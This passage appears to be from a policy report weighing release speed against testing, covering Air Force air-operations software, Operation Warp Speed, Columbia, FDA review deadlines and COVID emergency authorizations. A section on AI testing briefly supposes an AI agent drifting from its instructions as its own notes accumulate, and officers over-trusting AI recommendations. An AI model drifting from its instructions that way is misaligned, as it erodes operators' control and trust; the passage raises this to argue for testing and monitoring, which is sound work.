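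The next annual report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), recorded some progress. The office published a report in May 2025 on the risks of fielding Block 20 early, and in September it approved a test strategy, almost four years after the rules required one. But operational testing had still not begun, and the Air Force had moved its start from late 2025 to the first three months of 2026 "due to system maturity". In February 2025 testers again visited a center that had Block 20 installed and again did not get usable data on it, this time partly because of inadequate support from the program office.

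Meanwhile the Air Force was adding a vendor's suite of applications to the old system as a stopgap. The test office repeated some of its requests for years. In 2020 it asked the Air Force for a way to collect data on how reliably the centers' systems run, which it already called a long-standing requirement, and it was still asking in the report published in March 2026.

Faults in other programs suggest what a test might find. In the same report, the office judged MedCOP, a program that shows commanders the state of medical units and supplies, not operationally effective because it displayed data from outside sources inaccurately and users had to check other systems. In trials of related software for recording battlefield treatment, patients' records did not always transfer between applications, so a doctor might not know which drugs a patient had already received. An upgrade to a system that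 distributes encryption keys broke a function that had worked before. Security scans don't look for these kinds of faults, and air operations software also combines data from many programs and changes often.

By comparison, the Air Force did test updates to the old system, Increment 10.1, and found one of them not suitable for use in the field. The test of that update ran from October 2024 to April 2025, partly because it needed extra work at a real center, and the Air Force fielded the update in the same fiscal year. So testing was possible in this program. Keeping the old system as the main one has also limited the danger from Block 20, because staff can fall back on it.

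### The people behind the pipeline

In 2025 Kessel Run's leader, Colonel Richard Lopez, replaced its mixed teams of military coders and contractors with a "government-led, vendor-managed" model. Each group of products now has one company that builds it and is responsible for the result, while government engineers direct the work. Lopez said the unit would keep its modern methods and work with vendors every day. An engineer who had been there since 2019 told a magazine that the Pentagon had always bought software this way and had mostly got "monstrosities".

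Bryon Kroger, one of the founders, thinks the unit was already failing by 2022. He blames some of his own early decisions and the Air Force, which sent coders on six-month assignments. "We were turning over 50 percent of our staff every six months," he said. Those who came for three years often never worked on software again, and the top leaders rotated every two years. Beachkofski said that by the time he left in 2022, the unit was drifting from its methods, mainly because of cuts to the training budget.

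Staff turnover affects authorization as well as morale. The department's criteria for a cATO cover the platform, the processes and the team's skills, so an official who approves a pipeline is also trusting the people who run it. If half of them leave within six months and nobody pays to train their replacements, the approval is based on a team that no longer exists. A dashboard will show a missing patch, but it is unlikely to show that the engineer who understood the alerts has left.

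Kroger agrees with the move to vendors because developing expert military coders takes years, and he thinks the Air Force doesn't have that long. But he agrees only if the officers who write the contracts understand software, and the anonymous engineer doubts that many do.

Kessel Run began planning again in early 2026, according to *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The new program was to follow upgrades that contractors had begun before the Air Force brought much of the work in-house.

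### Fixes on the shelf

The case for speed is that slow approval can kill people. Carroll's study opens with a former intelligence officer who believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died". The officer said fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf" until they got through the ATO process.

Carroll took the quotation from a podcast episode featuring Kroger, whose company, Rise8, develops military software and promotes continuous authorization. In its playbook, Rise8 argues that democracy "hangs in the balance". Kroger's stake in the practice is a reason for caution but not for dismissal, because people often start such companies after seeing the problem up close. But the passage doesn't identify a strike, a particular repair or the length of any delay, and Carroll writes only that civilians "may have died". An inquiry could compare the date a fix was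 ready with the date of the strike.

There is very little data on approvals. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for a baseline on how long ATOs take and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. People also measure from different starting points. Suppose a program signs its contract in January 2024, learns the official's requirements in October, submits a complete package in June 2025 and gets its ATO that September. The program manager counts 20 months from the contract, the contractor counts 11 from learning the requirements, and the official counts 3 from the submission. Each can cite an accurate number when they argue about who is to blame, and without a baseline or an agreed starting point, nobody can show that a reform has saved time.

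Congress has started to change the incentives by making officials explain delays as well as breaches. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires deadlines for ATO decisions, a way to appeal when they stall, written reasons for delays, and reports to Congress twice a year. The reports could provide the missing baseline, if the department always counts from the same starting point. But they would measure only speed, so to judge the risks of faster approval, Congress would also need figures on break-ins and failures for systems approved quickly and slowly.

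Carroll wants to go further and have AI agents continuously attack any system that meets a short published list of critical controls. These attacks would replace most of the remaining checklist. Carroll acknowledges that staff may trust the agents too much. In a related plan for reusing approvals, Carroll would exclude nuclear command systems. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had proposed skipping all compliance checks before authorization. Carroll rejects that because no financial penalty can repair a leak of sensitive data.

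If the account of the civilian deaths is right, it is a strong argument against making repairs wait for paperwork, but a much weaker one against operational testing. Hegseth's January 2026 memo listed both among the "blockers" to eliminate. The Pentagon built the means to release software quickly, along with the security checks that fit inside a pipeline, and at Kessel Run those checks held up fairly well against a limited attack. It put off having independent testers determine whether the software works for the people who direct an air war and whether it would survive an attack by a determined enemy.

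The testing did not have to wait. The test office was asking the Air Force for one test a year at a center already using Block 20, not for the software to be held back until it passed. Each test would have taken some staff time but need not have delayed any release.

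## Overlapping work and fixed deadlines

The Air Force could have tested Block 20 at a working center while its developers kept improving it. Overlapping steps in this way speeds up a project without dropping any of them. The other common method is to set a deadline and do whatever work fits before it.

In the drone example, an army that overlaps its work books the test range before the update is finished. It also installs the update on every unit's machines while the testers run their four rounds, but leaves it switched off until it passes. If the update fails, the army has wasted some labor. An army with a fixed date announces that the update goes out on Friday, and the testers run only as many rounds as they can by then.

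### Eleven months to a vaccine

Developing a vaccine can take 10 years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). In 2020 two COVID-19 vaccines went from a published genetic sequence to public use in 11 months. The United States ran its effort through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments that began in May 2020 and aimed to deliver the first doses by January 2021.

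The developers of Covid-19 vaccines had a long head start. By 2017, scientists working on related coronaviruses had learned how to lock the spike protein into the shape that best trains the immune system. Others had spent decades on messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a protein. So when Chinese researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design in two days.

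Moderna's first volunteer got an injection on 16 March, in a trial that began with 45 people. In April the government committed up to $483 million to the vaccine's development. A second trial, with 600 people, started at the end of May. The main trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, started on 27 July while the second was still running. On 11 August the government ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, more than three months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. On 30 November Moderna reported a final count of 185 COVID-19 cases among volunteers who got a placebo and 11 among those who got the vaccine, and applied for authorization the same day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and vaccines may be sold in the United States, granted it on 18 December.

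Pfizer and its partner BioNTech ran their trial phases as one continuous study, which eventually enrolled about 44,000 people. They took no development money from Warp Speed. The US government agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized the vaccine, so Pfizer bore the risk of making doses before authorization. British regulators began reading the data in batches in October, before the trial had a result, and authorized the vaccine on 2 December. The FDA followed on 11 December.

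### Time saved from waiting and time saved from testing

Vaccine developers usually finish one step and look at the results before they pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that vaccine companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing during the trials. It also noted that some human trials overlapped with animal studies, though development otherwise followed traditional practice.

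| Usual practice | What developers did in 2020 | What they risked |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each trial phase before starting the next | Started the next phase on early results | Money, and some risk to volunteers |
| Finish the main animal studies first | Ran them alongside human trials | Some risk to volunteers |
| Manufacture at scale after the trials succeed | Manufactured during the trials | Money for doses that might be useless |
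| Submit the data when they are complete | Sent British regulators data in batches | Reviewers' time |
| Follow volunteers for a year or more before use | Followed them for about two months | Knowledge of how long protection lasts |

Only the change in the last row removed any testing before release. The main trials were also fast because their length depended on the number of cases, not a set number of days. If infections had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. Pfizer had planned to first look at its results after 32 cases, but after talks with the FDA it agreed to wait for more, and it had 94 by the time it looked.

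The money was at risk. Merck dropped both its vaccines in January 2021, and Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older people. At a Baltimore factory run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions, workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. The plant stopped production in April 2021 at the FDA's request, and congressional investigators later found that Emergent's quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. Reuters reported that the program put more than $30 billion in total into developing, making and buying vaccines.

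Buying doses early can still be worth the money. Suppose the government orders $1.5 billion worth of doses of a vaccine that has an even chance of failing. It loses $750 million on average. If having the doses three months sooner prevents 1,000 deaths, the loss is $750,000 per death prevented. US agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million. COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day when the FDA authorized the first vaccine.

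Overlap also creates a risk of bias, because people who have already stockpiled doses have a reason to interpret the results favorably. The companies limited this risk by not learning who had received the vaccine and by leaving the interim comparisons to independent boards. The drone army lacks this safeguard if the commander who ordered the early installation also judges the tests.

### What the shorter follow-up missed

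Pfizer's vaccine was 96 percent effective in the first two months after the second dose and about 84 percent after four months. Doubling the number of volunteers would not have revealed the decline sooner, because immunity takes time to fade. Once the vaccines were in use, the companies offered them to volunteers in the placebo group. That was fair to the volunteers, but it ended the best comparison for measuring longer-term effects.

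Rare side effects are a different problem. If none of 15,000 vaccinated volunteers has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 5,000 people. After many more people were vaccinated, doctors found that Pfizer's second dose caused heart inflammation in roughly 1 in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17, usually within days. Following the volunteers for another year would probably not have uncovered it.

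An extra six months of follow-up would have run through the deadliest winter of the pandemic, so stopping at two months looks right. But it meant giving up some knowledge, whereas overlapping the trials mostly cost money.

### A countdown to 19 February 2004

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined how a deadline had shaped NASA's decisions.

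NASA planned to launch a connecting module on 19 February 2004 that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress were watching to see whether NASA could keep to a plan. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Meeting the date would take ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months.

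In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. NASA had classified earlier foam losses from that area as anomalies, which engineers had to resolve. This time managers instead ordered a study and let its due date slip until after Columbia's launch, and two shuttles flew in the meantime. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of its wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. They treated the strike on Columbia mainly as a repair job that might delay later flights.

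The board concluded that the commitment to the date had influenced many decisions before the launch and may have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. This kind of influence is a more common danger than a manager who knowingly risks a crew's lives. Calling the foam a maintenance issue let managers keep flying, because a safety problem would have forced them to stop and miss the date.

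One weakness in the board's case is that shuttles had shed foam for two decades, and NASA had come to accept it, before anyone set the 2004 date. A single accident also can't show how much harm the deadline did. NASA later gave some engineers independent authority over technical standards.

### The FDA's review clock

The FDA has made hundreds of decisions under deadlines, but in the two decades before 1992 it had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act had companies pay fees that funded more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to finish 90% of reviews on time, within 6 months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for others. It could lose the fees if it missed these targets. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The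 law both added reviewers, which shortens queues, and set deadlines, which push reviewers to finish.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied new drugs approved from 1950 to 2005. They found that once the FDA's review deadlines were in force, approvals bunched up just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious the FDA requires. The estimates were imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

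FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter's team corrected them and stood by its conclusion. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data on 1,034 drugs. The evidence on timing is strong. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six, when its deadline fell, as in month four. By month eight the rate had dropped to about a twelfth of the peak. For ordinary drugs the peak came in month 12, and when the deadline moved to month 10, so did the peak.

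The safety evidence is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Given the standard errors, the odds ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from roughly 1.5 to 32.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from hurrying the last steps of a review, which include consulting outside advisers and writing the label that tells doctors about dangers and doses. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs were also less likely to go before an advisory committee once the deadlines existed. A missed deadline is visible immediately, but a poor label may cause trouble years later, and people may not trace the trouble back to it. The drop in approvals after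 each deadline suggests another problem, which is that reviewers have less reason to hurry with a drug that is already late.

The main alternative explanation is that the drugs differed to begin with. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, some of which the FDA had probably sent back for more evidence. The data exclude drugs the agency never approved. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 study with a cleaned dataset and more controls, and found that the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

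Evidence from another kind of deadline supports Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays. About 20 percent of approvals come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Patients taking drugs approved during these surges had more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This pattern is harder to blame on difficult drugs, because these dates don't depend on how complicated an application is, though companies do choose when to apply.

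Even if the safety effect is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients more than a year sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced new priority vouchers to speed up its review of selected drugs. A voucher holder could expect a decision in one to two months instead of six or more, according to the agency's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Makary's priorities* that Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, wanted to apply the urgency of Operation Warp Speed to the program.

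The comparison is partly fair. Voucher holders can submit their applications in parts, so reviewers start before the file is complete, and the FDA says its approval standards are unchanged. But Warp Speed spent billions to remove waiting from a process that took years. The voucher program mainly shortens the review itself, and the agency had just lost many of its reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before. Moving reviewers to voucher drugs also delays other applications.

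Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), which also pointed out that Congress had not specifically authorized the program and that the selection process was opaque. The qualifying priorities include lower prices and manufacturing in the United States, which may be worthwhile but don't make a drug easier to review.

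Critics inside and outside the agency doubted that reviewers could do the work in time. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, unnamed officials told the Associated Press that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The consumer group Public Citizen called the timeline dangerously short in *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026).

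By January 2026 at least seven voucher reviews had begun and four had fallen behind schedule, Reuters found from internal documents. FDA scientists delayed a decision on Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes drug, by more than a month over reports of side effects, including a death. They delayed another, on a drug for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the potential for abuse. The health policy scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch called this "a very good sign". The scientists could delay these decisions because the FDA had reserved its staff's right to extend any review, a rule that favors caution when it conflicts with speed.

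The faster review of Tzield still left the FDA with a hard judgment about the drug's benefits and risks. In May 2026 FDA staff favored approval, but the director of the agency's drug center, Tracy Beth Høeg, thought the benefits might not outweigh the risks of cancer and of Epstein-Barr virus. S K and Sunny (2026), in *Sanofi asks to pull diabetes drug out of FDA voucher program*, relayed a STAT News report that Sanofi had asked to leave the program. The company said three of more than 1,000 patients treated over 30 years had developed cancer, with no established link to the drug.

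Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denied it. McGovern (2026) wrote in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 12 of the 22 voucher drugs had won approval by then, some at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Career scientists were again setting the timelines for the nine drugs left in the program.

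It will take years to find out whether the haste made any of the 12 drugs less safe, and 12 may be too few to ever tell. If 3 in 100 new drugs normally leave the market for safety reasons, and the short reviews tripled that rate, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all 12 stayed on sale.

### Which AI tests can overlap

Much of the work around an AI test can overlap with development. While engineers are still training a model, testers can write the test cases, build the simulator, get their security clearances and agree on what result would stop the release. Vendors can also let them try the model early. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models counts from public release, so Pentagon testers who got each model a month earlier would have twice as long under the same rule.

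Testers have to test the version that is released. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine design in January 2020 and tested that design all year. AI developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so early test results may not hold for the final version. Repeating the most important tests on that version would catch some of the differences, but testers can't start until developers stop changing the model.

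Testing for rare failures takes many trials but not necessarily much time. To be 95 percent confident that the drone update attacks friendly aircraft on fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions, the army needs about 30,000 missions without such an attack. A unit that flies 100 missions a month would need 25 years to fly that many. A thousand computers could simulate them overnight, just as enrolling 30,000 volunteers let Moderna count its cases within months. But the simulation can only include situations that somebody thought of, so it gives little evidence about how the update would respond to an enemy's new trick.

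Other things take time however many testers or computers the army has. Programmers can't confirm that a repair works before they have found the fault. An enemy needs some weeks to notice a new system and adapt to it. Officers who check every recommendation in the first week may approve them without checking in the eighth, after hundreds of correct ones. Watching 800 officers for one week would not reveal that. It also takes time to see how talking to a chatbot every day for months affects people, or whether an AI agent that works from its own notes drifts from its instructions as the notes accumulate.

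An institution that can't wait for these results can still release in stages, provided it can withdraw the system quickly. It might start with one unit, monitor the system there, and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The vaccine makers did something similar when they kept following their volunteers after authorization.

Leaders who must announce a release date can publish the list of required tests at the same time, before anyone knows which ones will run late. For example, if a military drone is due for release on Friday and testers have finished only three of four required rounds, the commander has to either postpone the release or sign a waiver for the fourth. Some AI companies have cut their testing time as a launch approached, and without a published list, outsiders can't tell which tests they dropped.

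## Emergency authorization during the pandemic

US drug law has a rule for how much evidence is enough in an emergency, which a commander who waives the fourth round of tests usually lacks. In a declared emergency, the FDA may allow people to use an unapproved product on weaker evidence than usual, and may later withdraw that permission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency used these emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for drugs, tests, plasma and vaccines. It worked under the same law each time but resisted pressure more in some cases than in others.

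### How the law works

Congress created the power after the attacks of September 2001. Before 2020 the FDA had used it for only one vaccine, an existing anthrax shot, in 2005. The procedure, as FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains it, has four parts:

1. The health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The declaration must rest on a finding of an actual or potential emergency, or of a serious threat, by the health, defense or homeland security secretary.
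2. The FDA checks the product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks.
3. The FDA sets conditions. These can limit who gets the product, and they require makers or doctors to inform patients and report side effects.
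4. The FDA may revise or revoke the authorization if the product stops meeting the criteria, or if other circumstances make that appropriate to protect public health. An authorization also ends when the secretary ends the declaration behind it.

| | Emergency authorization | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Only under a declaration | At any time |
| Proof that it works | Reasonable to believe it may | Substantial evidence from well-controlled trials |
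| Approved alternatives | Rule it out if adequate and available | Don't matter |
| Review of a COVID-19 vaccine | Several weeks | Many months |
| Duration | Until revoked or the declaration ends | Indefinite |

The word "potential" lets the FDA count laboratory and animal results before anyone has finished a human trial. The agency can ask for more than the legal minimum, which matters because a risk can be acceptable in one product and not in another. Suppose a product seriously injures one person in 10,000. Doctors might accept that risk in a treatment for hospital patients, many of whom would otherwise die. A vaccine with the same risk would seriously injure 10,000 people if 100 million healthy people took it.

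The law's criteria also don't prevent the health secretary or the FDA's commissioner from pressuring the agency's scientists. The law gives authorization decisions to the secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner, and the president can dismiss both.

### Seventy-nine days of hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020 President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could be a "game changer" against COVID-19. Two days later he tweeted that doctors should start using it immediately. The declaration allowing emergency authorization of drugs took effect on 27 March. The next day BARDA, the government office that develops medicines for emergencies, requested an authorization for hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine, and the FDA granted it.

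The evidence was thin. It included laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French survey of 20 patients (FDA, 2020). Neither group was in a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The FDA limited the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA at the time, later said in a whistleblower complaint that his superiors had wanted much wider access and that he had sought the narrower terms as a compromise. If so, the conditions were a safeguard that narrowed the release but did not stop it.

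On 15 June the FDA revoked the authorization. By then the British RECOVERY trial had compared 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine with 3,132 on usual care. About 26 percent of those on the drug and 24 percent of those on usual care died within 28 days, so the drug showed no benefit. The FDA also cited reports of heart problems.

A second reason for the reversal emerged when FDA pharmacologists re-examined the studies behind the March decision. Those studies had compared the total amount of drug in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a laboratory dish. But much of the drug in the lungs sits inside cells, so the fair comparison is with the amount that circulates freely, which was far too low. A reviewer with another week in March might have noticed this. Citeline's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn's 'Move Fast, Course Correct'* linked the reversal to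 the approach of Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner. The correction came quickly only because researchers in another country were running the trial that the American authorization did not require.

Revocation also did not fully undo the effects of the authorization. Patients already taking the stockpiled pills could finish their treatment if their doctors thought it necessary. Hydroxychloroquine was still approved for malaria and lupus, so doctors could keep prescribing it for COVID-19.

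The White House then tried to get the authorization restored. Investigators for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that Steven Hatfill, a volunteer working for trade adviser Peter Navarro, drafted a new request and arranged for a Michigan hospital system to submit it as its own. Hatfill wrote to an ally about a coming "knife fight" with the FDA. The agency denied the request in August, and Hahn later acknowledged that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. Democrats led the panel (PBS NewsHour, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), but its account relies largely on the officials' own emails and on interviews.

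The FDA gave in to pressure in March and resisted it in August. By August it had a large randomized trial to point to.

### Antibody tests and plasma

From 16 March 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without even a weak authorization. Companies had to check the tests' accuracy themselves, notify the agency and include a warning. Well over 100 tests reached the market, and many were inaccurate.

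On 4 May the FDA changed its policy. It gave commercial test makers ten business days to apply for an authorization and set minimum standards. A test had to detect at least 90 percent of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95 percent of people who had not been infected.

Even that standard was modest. In a town of 1,000 people where 50 have had the virus, a test that meets the standard correctly identifies 45 of them. It also gives false positives to about 48 of the other 950, so just over half of the positive results are wrong. If the test correctly clears only 85 percent of uninfected people, the number of false positives rises to about 140. People who trust a false positive may stop taking precautions. In 2021 Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, two of the FDA officials responsible for tests, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the March policy had been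 flawed.

The FDA faced more direct pressure over convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) thought the data were too weak to authorize it. The NIH director told Hahn that Trump was dismayed that the NIH might be putting up roadblocks. Trump then publicly accused the FDA of stalling and being part of the "deep state". On 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention opened, the FDA authorized plasma and the White House called a press conference.

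Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 patients. The figure came from a national program in which 8.9 percent of patients who got plasma rich in antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7 percent of those who got plasma with few. That is about 35 percent fewer deaths, but only about 5 fewer per 100 patients. The program also had no untreated group, so it could not show that plasma was better than no plasma. Hahn apologized publicly the next day, without clearing the apology through the administration's usual channels. The authorization stayed in force.

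By then the program had treated more than 70,000 people. The RECOVERY trial later randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24 percent of each group died. Much of the early evidence on plasma was of little use because nobody had organized the treatment to test whether plasma worked. The NIH's objections briefly delayed the release but did not lead to a trial. The FDA now lists the plasma authorization among those it has revoked.

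### Two months of follow-up

In September 2020 the FDA drafted guidance on what it would expect before authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine. The central requirement was a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning at least half the volunteers had passed the two-month mark. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, explained that most of the serious reactions that worried the agency, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

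A trial reaches a median of two months' follow-up sooner than a minimum of two months. In a trial of 44,000 people, half of whom get the vaccine, the median is reached once about 11,000 vaccinated volunteers have passed two months, when the last to enroll may be only a few weeks in. Marks said a median of seven weeks would be enough. The agency also wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccine recipients and at least five severe cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse.

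The rule would make authorization before the 3 November presidential election nearly impossible. Officials in the health secretary's office questioned whether the FDA should ask for so much, and White House officials objected to the two-month requirement. On 23 September Trump called the guidance a political move and said the White House might or might not approve it. On 5 October a senior official confirmed that the White House had blocked it, arguing that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the delay, according to WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* (2020).

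The FDA had another way to publish its advice, because it releases papers before public meetings of its committee of outside vaccine experts, and one was set for 22 October. On the morning of 6 October it posted the papers with an appendix that summarized its advice to vaccine makers, including the two months. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, phoned to say the formal guidance was approved, and the FDA published it that afternoon. Trump tweeted that it was "just another political hit job".

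### Why the rule held

Several things helped the FDA keep the rule.

- **Career staff.** Marks had told Reuters in August that he would resign if the agency approved an unproven vaccine. His staff had also given each developer the standard before the White House finished reviewing it.
- **The committee.** The FDA had promised a public meeting on each vaccine. Experts quoted in Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* thought it would be hard to rush a vaccine past the committee without its members sounding an alarm.
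- **The companies.** On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine developers had pledged to apply only after a large trial met the FDA's requirements. Their trade groups also backed publication of the guidance.
- **Published criteria.** While the draft was under review, Hahn argued against changing it because the press would report any change and public confidence would fall further. Once the criteria were public, nobody could lower them quietly.

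The companies' support was partly self-interested. They were about to offer a new product to hundreds of millions of healthy people, many of whom suspected that politicians were rushing it, and the FDA's endorsement mattered more to the companies than saving a few weeks. This gave them an interest in strict regulation that drug makers do not always have.

The earlier releases had few of these protections.

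| Before release | Hydroxychloroquine | Antibody tests | Plasma | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large randomized trial | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public committee meeting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Detailed public standard for the evidence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Makers' joint pledge to wait | No | No | No | Yes |

Because all four protections occurred together, these cases can't show which mattered most. The vaccine decision also came last, after the agency had embarrassed itself twice, which may have strengthened its resistance.

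Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who sat on Pfizer's board, doubted that the fight mattered. He could think of few moments with so much political dust "for so little actual practical effect", BioPharma Dive reported. The companies already knew the standard and meant to follow it. Even Pfizer, which was furthest ahead, was unlikely to reach the two-month median until mid-November.

He was largely right about the dates. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, after the election, and applied on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The two-month rule therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days. Pfizer's earlier agreement to wait for more than 32 cases before looking at its data may have done more to delay the results until after the election.

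But Gottlieb's argument covers only the companies. Publishing the guidance also restricted the FDA and the people above it, who could no longer accept one month of data from a favored developer without the public noticing. In May 2020, 72 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would probably or definitely get a vaccine. The share fell to 51 percent by September and rose to 60 percent by late November. The good trial results surely explain some of the recovery, but nobody can say how much the guidance added.

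The pressure continued until the day of authorization. On 10 December the outside committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, in favor of Pfizer's vaccine. The Washington Post reported that on 11 December Meadows told Hahn to authorize it by that evening or resign. Hahn said this account of the call was untrue. The FDA authorized the vaccine that night, and by then pressure could change the timing only by hours.

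### The Johnson & Johnson pause

The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept watching for rare side effects after vaccines were released, partly through a national system where doctors, manufacturers and patients report health problems after vaccination. In February 2021 the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. On 13 April the two agencies recommended pausing its use because six women between 18 and 48 had developed blood clots in the brain together with a low platelet count, an unusual combination, after receiving it. One had died. More than 6.8 million doses of the vaccine had been given in the country by then.

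The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then, after about 8 million doses, they had found 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The rate among women under 50 was about 7 per million. A trial would have needed to vaccinate about 430,000 women of that age to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case.

The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases, and they found them. It also alerted doctors to the condition, which could get worse if they treated it with heparin, the usual drug for clots. But the agencies could have warned doctors without stopping vaccinations.

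A CDC analysis of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would prevent about 300 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and cause 7 clotting cases. The same number given to women of 50 or older would prevent nearly 400 deaths and cause about one clotting case. On those numbers, stopping the vaccine for older people did more harm than good unless they could quickly get a different one. Most could, since Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5 percent of the doses given by then. Stopping it probably did the most harm to people who would find it hard to arrange another appointment, such as those in homeless shelters.

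Critics said the pause would frighten people away from all the vaccines. Supporters said that hiding a fatal side effect would do more damage once it came out. Polling by KFF, a health research organization, offers some support for each side. After the pause, 46 percent of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69 percent for Pfizer's and Moderna's. But the share who had been vaccinated or wanted a shot as soon as possible did not fall. Daily vaccinations peaked in mid-April at about 3.4 million doses and then declined, but by then the people most eager for a vaccine had mostly received one.

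The damage therefore seems to have fallen mainly on one brand, and the concern about it turned out to be justified. As reports grew to 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022 to adults who could not or would not take another. It revoked the authorization in June 2023 at the company's request. The pause is one of the clearest cases in this field of a safeguard stopping a product already in use. Officials could act on six reports because they had kept the power to pause the vaccine and had a system for detecting problems. Stopping it was also easier because two other vaccines were available.

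### Was the FDA too slow?

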